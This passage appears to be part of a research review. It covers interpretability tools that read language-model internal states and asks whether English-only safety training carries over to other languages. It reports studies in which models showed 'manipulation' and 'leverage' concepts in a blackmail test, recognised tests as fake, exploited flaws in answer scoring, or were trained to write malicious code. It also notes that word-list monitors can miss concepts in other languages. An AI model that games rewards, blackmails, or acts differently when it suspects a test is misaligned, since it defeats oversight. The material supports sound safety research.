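The Jacobian lens avoids hand-written labels because its readings are already words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used it to look for thoughts that Claude models hadn't written down. During alignment tests, words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the readings even when the output contained nothing so explicit.

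"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared, which suggests that the model had recognised some scenarios as tests. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it hadn't before. The lens also gave clues about two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that exploited flaws in how its answers were scored, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code.

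The main limit of the basic lens in an audit is that it shows only single tokens. It can show "reward" and "bias", but an investigator has to work out that they belong together. A monitor that searches the lens's output for a list of English alarm words could miss the same idea in another language. Translating the list wouldn't help much where the tokenizer splits the translated words into several tokens.

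Removing a concept raises the same problem. The lens sometimes shows "fake" together with its Chinese equivalent, so an auditor who removed only the English vector might leave part of the concept in place. The lens also covers only part of what a model represents, since the combinations of word vectors it identifies account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal states.

### Why the explanations come out in English

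In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a tool that writes whole paragraphs about an internal state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives an internal state h and writes an explanation. The other reads only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the state, giving ĥ. Training rewards explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions, which the researchers measure as

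FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average state. Guessing h̄ every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The explanations are in English and can read like a transcript of the model's thoughts, but this doesn't prove that Claude thinks in English. For example, in a safety test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, one explanation described the situation as a constructed scenario meant to manipulate Claude.

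But the explanations are in English because of the training. Before rewarding any reconstructions, the researchers trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written in response to an English prompt. The summaries had short paragraphs with bold headings, and the autoencoder's explanations kept this style to the end of training. The English is no more evidence of how Claude thinks than the headings are. In some early runs without this first stage, the explanations turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved, so accurate reconstruction doesn't require readable English.

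The researchers also translated finished explanations into French before passing them to the second copy, and the reconstructions were only slightly worse. So most of the useful information was in the explanation's meaning, not its English wording. The result doesn't prove that the original state was language-neutral either, since the second copy can read French and might convert it into whatever form the model uses.

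The tool can still give evidence about which language a model will use. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before Claude used it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The evidence comes from which languages the explanations mentioned, so it would have been the same if the explanations had been written in French.

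Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI investigator had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Without access to the model's training data, the investigator succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder's explanations and less than 3% without them. The model exploited biases in the system that scored its answers. The explanations could describe this as a single idea, which the basic Jacobian lens can't.

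The explanations often include invented details, such as phrases that never appeared in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. An overseer who can't read the original conversation will have trouble spotting invented details, so their frequency needs to be measured in each language where people use the tool.

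### Checks for a claim about a feature

Anyone who says that a feature represents threats, or that a probe detects harm, in every language should start with parallel texts. The feature should be active on translations of the same passage and inactive on unrelated passages in the same languages. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, show why the unrelated passages matter. They sorted internal states into clusters and measured how much an English sentence and a Mandarin one had in common:

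shared = Σ min(p_English(c), p_Mandarin(c)), summed over all clusters c

where p(c) is the share of a sentence's cluster activity that falls in cluster c. They did this for 5,000 pairs of translations, then shuffled the Mandarin sentences and measured again:

| Model | Translations | Shuffled sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
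| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

Most of the apparent sharing remained when the sentences were unrelated. Qwen3-32B had the highest raw score, but the smaller Qwen3-4B's score rose more when the sentences were true translations. Anthropic's overlap test on Claude 3.5 Haiku also used unrelated paragraphs to account for this.

Tests shouldn't rely only on translations, since people rarely write like a translated benchmark. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares literal translations with culturally adapted prompts in Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili. Fluent speakers should also check that harmless requests are still harmless after translation.

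The next step is to count misses and false alarms separately for each language, at the threshold the monitor will use. An average over languages can hide a failure in Amharic behind good results in French and Spanish. The harmless cases should include ones that look harmful, as in Balani and Panda's hard test. Another useful check is how well a classifier could do from the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applied this check to well-known truth probes trained on statements comparing numbers. On statements about Spanish–English translations, the probes were right 97% of the time and a classifier that saw only the wording was right 49% of the time, so the probes must have picked up something other than wording.

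Finally, researchers should intervene on the feature in each language, because a feature can be active without affecting the answer. They can suppress a "threats" feature while the model reads a Thai threat, strengthen it while the model reads a harmless Thai message, and check whether the response changes as the label predicts. *The Score Is Not the Structure* compares each intervention with a random one of the same size, which helps avoid mistaking general disruption for a specific effect.

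The steering strength also needs adjusting for each language. Aziz and colleagues had to add more of the harmfulness direction in low-resource languages to get the most refusals. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found that refusal directions in the four African languages were almost unrelated to the English one, so steering that works in English may do little there at any reasonable strength. A fluent speaker should read the outputs, since steering too strongly can produce nonsense that an automatic grader may count as a refusal.

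## Does safety training done mostly in English carry over to other languages?

Developers do most safety training in English and hope that it works in other languages. If a model represents the harm in a request in much the same way in English and Swahili, and training ties refusal to that representation, then learning to refuse harmful requests in English should also lead it to refuse them in Swahili, even if its safety training contained no Swahili.

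For any one request, the model has to understand what the user wants, the concept of harm has to become active, and that concept has to lead to a refusal. Suppose these steps succeed with the following probabilities, which are invented:

| | Request understood | Harm concept active | Refusal follows | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| A low-resource language | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

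The last column multiplies the other three, which assumes that the steps fail independently. In this example, refusal training carries over perfectly, since an active harm concept leads to refusal 99% of the time in both languages. Yet the model fails to refuse 20% of harmful requests in the low-resource language, compared with 3% in English. More refusal training would hardly help, because even a perfect final step would only raise the low-resource refusal rate from 0.80 to 0.81. Raising understanding from 0.85 to 0.95 would increase that rate to 0.89.

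The steps probably don't fail independently, since a model is likely to miss the harm in a request it has only partly understood. But this has little effect on the total, which is 0.85 if the failures overlap as much as possible and 0.79 if they never coincide.

A model that fails to refuse a harmful request may still do no harm, because it may have misunderstood the request and written something useless. In one test in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), a failure rate of 63.81% combined 57.14% invalid responses with only 6.67% unsafe ones. Counting invalid responses as failures can make a model look far more dangerous than it is in a language it handles badly.

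### How far languages share a refusal mechanism

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) found that models appear to use the same direction in their internal states to refuse requests in many languages, which supports the last step of the argument. The paper also found a weakness in the step before it, because the models' internal states separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English.

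The amount of training text in a language doesn't fully explain how often a model refuses harmful requests in that language. When Llama 3.1 8B was given the same 572 harmful requests in 14 languages, it complied with 1.9% of them in English, 10.0% in Thai, 25.0% in Japanese and 82.9% in Yoruba. It complied more often in Japanese than in Thai, although there is much more Japanese text to train on.

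Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. She measured how well the model separated harmful from harmless requests with a silhouette score. For each request, this is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to requests of the same kind and b is the average distance to requests of the other kind. A score near 1 means two clearly separate groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

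| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The refusal direction for Belarusian was close to the English one, but those for the other three languages diverged from it. Strengthening the English direction inside the model cut harmful answers to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. This intervention supplies the refusal signal whether or not the model has recognised the harm, so it tests the final step almost in isolation. The invented example used 0.99 for that step in every language, which was too high for some of them.

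Belarusian may do well because it is similar to Russian, which has plenty of training text. Ivanova checked the Bashkir and Tajik translations using her background in related languages (Turkish and Farsi, respectively), so some errors may remain. Her results also come from a single model.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* measures how much of the English signal survives in its four African languages. Let r_en be the average difference between a model's states for harmful and safe prompts in English, and r_L the same difference in another language. The share of the English signal that remains is

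retained = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

This would be 100% if r_L were identical to r_en and 0% if the two were at right angles. It was below 10%, and often slightly negative, in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Adapting the prompts to local culture changed their direction little, so unfamiliar phrasing doesn't explain most of the loss.

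This weakens the hopeful argument, but it doesn't show that the models failed to represent the requests as harmful. They might represent harm along a different direction in Swahili, and the measurement covers internal states rather than answers. In the probe studies, models retained some information about harm in low-resource languages, though not always enough for difficult cases. The main results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may retain more.

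### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A high failure rate in one language could mean that the model is less safe in that language or that the test was harder. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together, based on which questions each pupil answered correctly. Here the models are the pupils, harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as correct.

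The study used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. It tested 16 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek at up to four levels of output randomness, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. Two of the researchers also graded 300 of them, and agreed with GPT-5.2 about whether a response was safe in 93% and 97% of cases.

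The probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Four of these quantities carry most of the interpretation:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder prompts are in this language overall |
| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond γ |

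The other two parameters are δ, which allows a model to be better or worse in a particular language, and α, which measures how sharply a prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones. English is the reference language, so γ, τ and δ are zero for English.

With α = 1 and δ = 0, a hypothetical model with θ = 2 has a σ(3) = 95% probability of responding safely in English to a prompt with β = −1. In a language with γ = 0.5, the probability falls to σ(2.5) = 92%. If the prompt also has τ = 2 in that language, the probability falls further, to σ(0.5) = 62%. A developer could address the first drop by improving the model's general performance in that language, but would need to examine this prompt and its translation to address the second.

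English drew more unsafe responses than any other language in 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 configurations of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. This is the most surprising result, because many researchers expected models to be least safe in low-resource languages. GPT models often were least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

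Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the prompts. They had another model flag responses that suggested incomprehension, such as requests for a translation or off-topic answers. It flagged about 2% of responses, and excluding them changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. This check could miss cases where Grok partly understood a prompt and refused as a precaution.

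The count of 22 configurations overstates how common the pattern is, because settings of the same model behave alike. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models. A second set of prompts, XSafety, also gave 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight Grok configurations dropped out and eight GPT configurations joined. XSafety also covers six different languages, so either the prompts or the languages could have caused the change. Most of the models are small, fast versions rather than their developers' most capable ones.

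A model that is best at understanding text and recognising harm in English could still refuse least in English if its developers had also trained it, mostly in English, to do what users ask. That willingness might carry over only partly to Bengali, just as refusal might. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers' different aims for helpfulness and safety could be responsible, but they do not explain the mechanism.

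### Do models refuse everything in the same way?

The argument that English safety training carries over to other languages assumes that refusal depends on a general concept of harm, rather than on separate rules for weapons, fraud and so on. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption with factor analysis, which checks whether a few underlying factors could explain why results in different categories rise and fall together. On MultiJail, the main factor explained 7.4 times as much variation as the next. On XSafety, the ratio was 3.3, just above their threshold of 3 for treating safety as a single ability.

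The researchers conclude that models refuse different harms mainly "through a shared mechanism", but their data show only that models which refuse one kind of harm tend to refuse others. This correlation doesn't establish a shared mechanism. Pupils who do well in maths also tend to do well in history, but that doesn't mean they use the same skill for both. The researchers couldn't examine the models' internals because the models are closed, and their analysis compares kinds of harm, not languages.

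In another test, they fitted the statistical model to nine languages and used it to predict which responses would be safe in the tenth. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.701 for predictions based only on each model's overall record. The statistical model had no information about the tenth language, so it relied on how safe each model was and how hard each prompt was in the other nine. Much of a model's safety behaviour therefore carries over between languages, though the level of safety may change.

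The exceptions were more common in the languages with the least training text. Even after accounting for each language's overall effect, 44% of the prompts tested for this were harder in Javanese than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other languages. Models also gave a mix of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt more often in low-resource languages, so testing each prompt only once is less reliable in those languages.

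Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations caused some of the most extreme values. Seven of the 15 largest values came from one prompt about hot-wiring a car, in seven languages. A native speaker found that the Bengali version asked about warming the car instead. The same prompt supplied at least seven of the 18 theft entries among the top 100, which weakens the finding that the gaps were largest for physical harms such as theft. Cultural differences may explain other cases. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with large gaps and found that 12 involved something unfamiliar in the other culture or sounded less threatening there.

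### English-only training that reduced toxicity

These studies test finished models, whose developers rarely disclose how much safety training they did in each language. To find out what English training does, researchers have to carry it out themselves. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models on 24,576 pairs of English continuations, one toxic and one not. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to reduce

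loss = −log σ(k[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred continuation and y⁻ the toxic one, π is the probability that the model gives a continuation, π₀ is that probability before training, and k is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred continuation becomes more likely relative to the toxic one. The formula involves only the language of the examples.

They then had the models continue toxic prompts in 17 languages, 25 times each, and measured how often at least one continuation was toxic:

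| Model | Before training | After training in English |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The improvement was smaller in the larger models, probably because Li and colleagues trained less than 2% of the parameters in those models but all of the parameters in the two smallest. The continuations also became somewhat less fluent.

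To explain the result, they looked at individual neurons in mGPT. The feed-forward part of a layer adds up the contributions of its neurons,

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where wⱼ is the fixed vector that neuron j writes and aⱼ is how active it is. They used a probe trained on English comments to find 100 neurons whose vectors pointed towards toxicity, 36 of which were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Applying the unembedding to their vectors showed that some raised the scores of words with similar meanings in several languages.

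The same 36 neurons, out of 196,608 of their kind in the model, were active on toxic prompts in many languages, and English training made them less active in all of those languages. Reducing their activity directly lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

Safety training in English carried over best to languages that the model represents most like English. Li and colleagues tested how accurately they could find a sentence's English translation by comparing the model's internal states. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages where this accuracy was higher (correlation 0.73). Hindi, Korean and Czech improved least. The study doesn't cover low-resource languages, where transfer is most doubtful, because the software that scored toxicity didn't support them.

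Training a model to avoid toxic language may also transfer across languages more easily than training it to refuse harmful requests. To avoid toxic language, a model only has to suppress certain words and ideas as it writes, without judging what the user intends. A polite request for something dangerous may activate none of these 36 neurons.

### English-only training for refusal

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on refusal in 12 European languages. They took public versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused reliably and trained them with DPO to refuse again. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful response. The lower-resource languages here are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have far more training text than Yoruba or Bashkir.

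| Training | Examples | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| All languages except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

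Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training isn't enough, and for the 70B model the difference between 9.06% and 0.77% supports this conclusion. In Slovenian, the English-only version gave harmful responses to 19.80% of the prompts. But training on fewer than 3,000 English examples removed most of the harmful responses in languages the training didn't include.

The balanced training also used 12 times as many examples as the English-only training. Some of its advantage may come from the number of examples rather than their languages, and there was no English-only run with 34,668 examples to test this. English-only training may also look more effective than it is, because Meta had already trained these models to refuse before someone removed that behaviour. The new examples may have restored the behaviour rather than taught it from scratch.

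In the 8B model, English-only training did better than balanced training for the lower-resource languages, but the model often stopped replying in the user's language. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The smaller model may have learned refusal together with writing in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the safest of the existing models in the comparison, almost always refused with the same English sentence. A refusal in English prevents the harm, but it may be of little use to someone who can't read it.

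Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. These are some of the percentages of harmful responses:

| Trained on | Tested in English | Tested in Czech | Tested in Lithuanian | Tested in Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94 | 2.41 | 3.41 | 6.16 |
| Czech | 10.50 | 1.24 | 16.11 | 18.82 |
| Lithuanian | 26.57 | 15.11 | 4.96 | 13.79 |
| Latvian | 35.00 | 23.89 | 18.04 | 8.07 |

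Safety training in English made the model safer in Latvian than training in Latvian did, while training in Latvian left many failures in English. This asymmetry suggests that refusal is not equally accessible from every language, which fits the steering experiments, where a shared space seemed easier to reach from English. Training also tended to carry over well between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese.

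All the test prompts were harmful, so the percentages can't show whether the models also began refusing harmless requests. Scores on general knowledge questions barely changed, which suggests that the models didn't lose much knowledge, but those questions don't test for this kind of overcaution.

### Training the shared parts

Some researchers now deliberately target the parts of a model that different languages share. In models that process both images and text, *One Anchor for All* (2026) finds neurons involved in safety across several languages, then trains only those neurons, using English data. This made the models safer in languages that were not part of the training. The method still needs data in other languages to find the neurons.

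*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also limits training to pathways that languages share. In one experiment, the researchers left one language out of training (Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian or Nepali), and the safety behaviour still carried over to it. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* instead uses a model's own safeguards in high-resource languages as the example for other languages. Only four of its ten test languages were in the training set, and the researchers report strong results in low-resource languages that weren't.

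*The Language Barrier* (2024) tested training directly in different languages, using translated data. Training in a high-resource language reduced harmful responses, but training in a low-resource language brought little or no improvement. This is what we would expect from the invented example if the model's main difficulty is understanding the request. Adding languages to the training worked better in the European experiment, probably because a 70-billion-parameter Llama already understands Slovenian fairly well.

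The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that safety methods mainly help in languages that were well represented in a model's original training, with limited gains elsewhere. A developer who wants a model to refuse reliably in Bashkir may therefore need ordinary Bashkir text as much as Bashkir examples of refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) nonetheless extends safety training to 60 languages, arguing that training mainly in English doesn't transfer reliably.

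### Tests by national safety institutes

Safety tests outside English are scarce. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Röttger and colleagues, in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were English-only, and a review by Yong and colleagues, which found a large research gap even for some high-resource languages.

Safety institutes and other government bodies from several countries and the European Union have run one of the broader tests, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Each language had up to 699 prompts, some of them harmless. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Native speakers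 checked the translations, and human judgments took precedence over an AI grader's.

Both models did somewhat worse outside English, including in Mandarin and Japanese, but scores in every language were within about 10–15% of the English results. The gap is much smaller than the one Ivanova found for Bashkir and Tajik, as expected, since nearly all the languages in the joint test have more training text. Protection was strongest for intellectual property and weakest against attempts to bypass safeguards.

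Part of the gap may come from low-quality text rather than unsafe content. A response had to be both safe and relevant to count as acceptable, and the models produced more invented or garbled text in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Some failures were clearly about safety. In five languages, including Mandarin and Kiswahili, models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful information anyway, so they seem to have recognised the harm without fully refusing.

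Refusals also varied in style. Responses in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct no, which would sound impolite. A grader that looks for the blunt refusals common in English could mark these as failures. Vij and colleagues found the AI grader a useful starting point but thought human review was still needed, especially when a response gave mixed signals. Most of their results come from one run with few annotators per language, and both models date from 2024, so the exact gap may differ for current models.

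### Honesty and other trained behaviour

Most of the evidence concerns refusal, which is relatively easy to score. But safety training also teaches models to be honest, to admit uncertainty and to disagree with users when they are wrong. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing multilingual tests for treating safety as a choice between refusing and complying. Such tests can miss a model that accepts a user's dangerous assumption when the user hasn't asked for anything it should refuse.

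*Pak3H* (2026) tests honesty with questions about common misconceptions, comparing an English set with an Urdu version adapted for Pakistan. GPT-4o-mini's truthfulness score fell from 88.29% in English to 74.11% in Urdu, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 42.25% to 25.00%. These large drops may have little to do with honesty, because a model that can't recall a fact in Urdu may repeat a misconception without any tendency to deceive. The adapted questions may also be harder.

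Internal evidence on deception looks more hopeful. The probe in *Rift* detected lies across languages, though only in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and on simple statements about capital cities. A shared representation of lying could allow honesty training to carry over to other languages, but it doesn't show that the training actually carries over.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) finds that models' moral judgments vary with language even on questions that people wrote in each language, so translation can't be the only cause. Disagreement on those questions was lowest for English, Spanish and Russian. It is hard to say how much of the variation reflects safety training, since models also learn moral views from ordinary text.

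A better test of honesty would be to train a model in English to admit when it doesn't know an answer, then compare its honesty in Swahili before and after the training. Researchers would also have to establish which questions the model can answer in each language. Otherwise, a model that admits ignorance more often in Swahili might seem more honest when it just knows less in that language.
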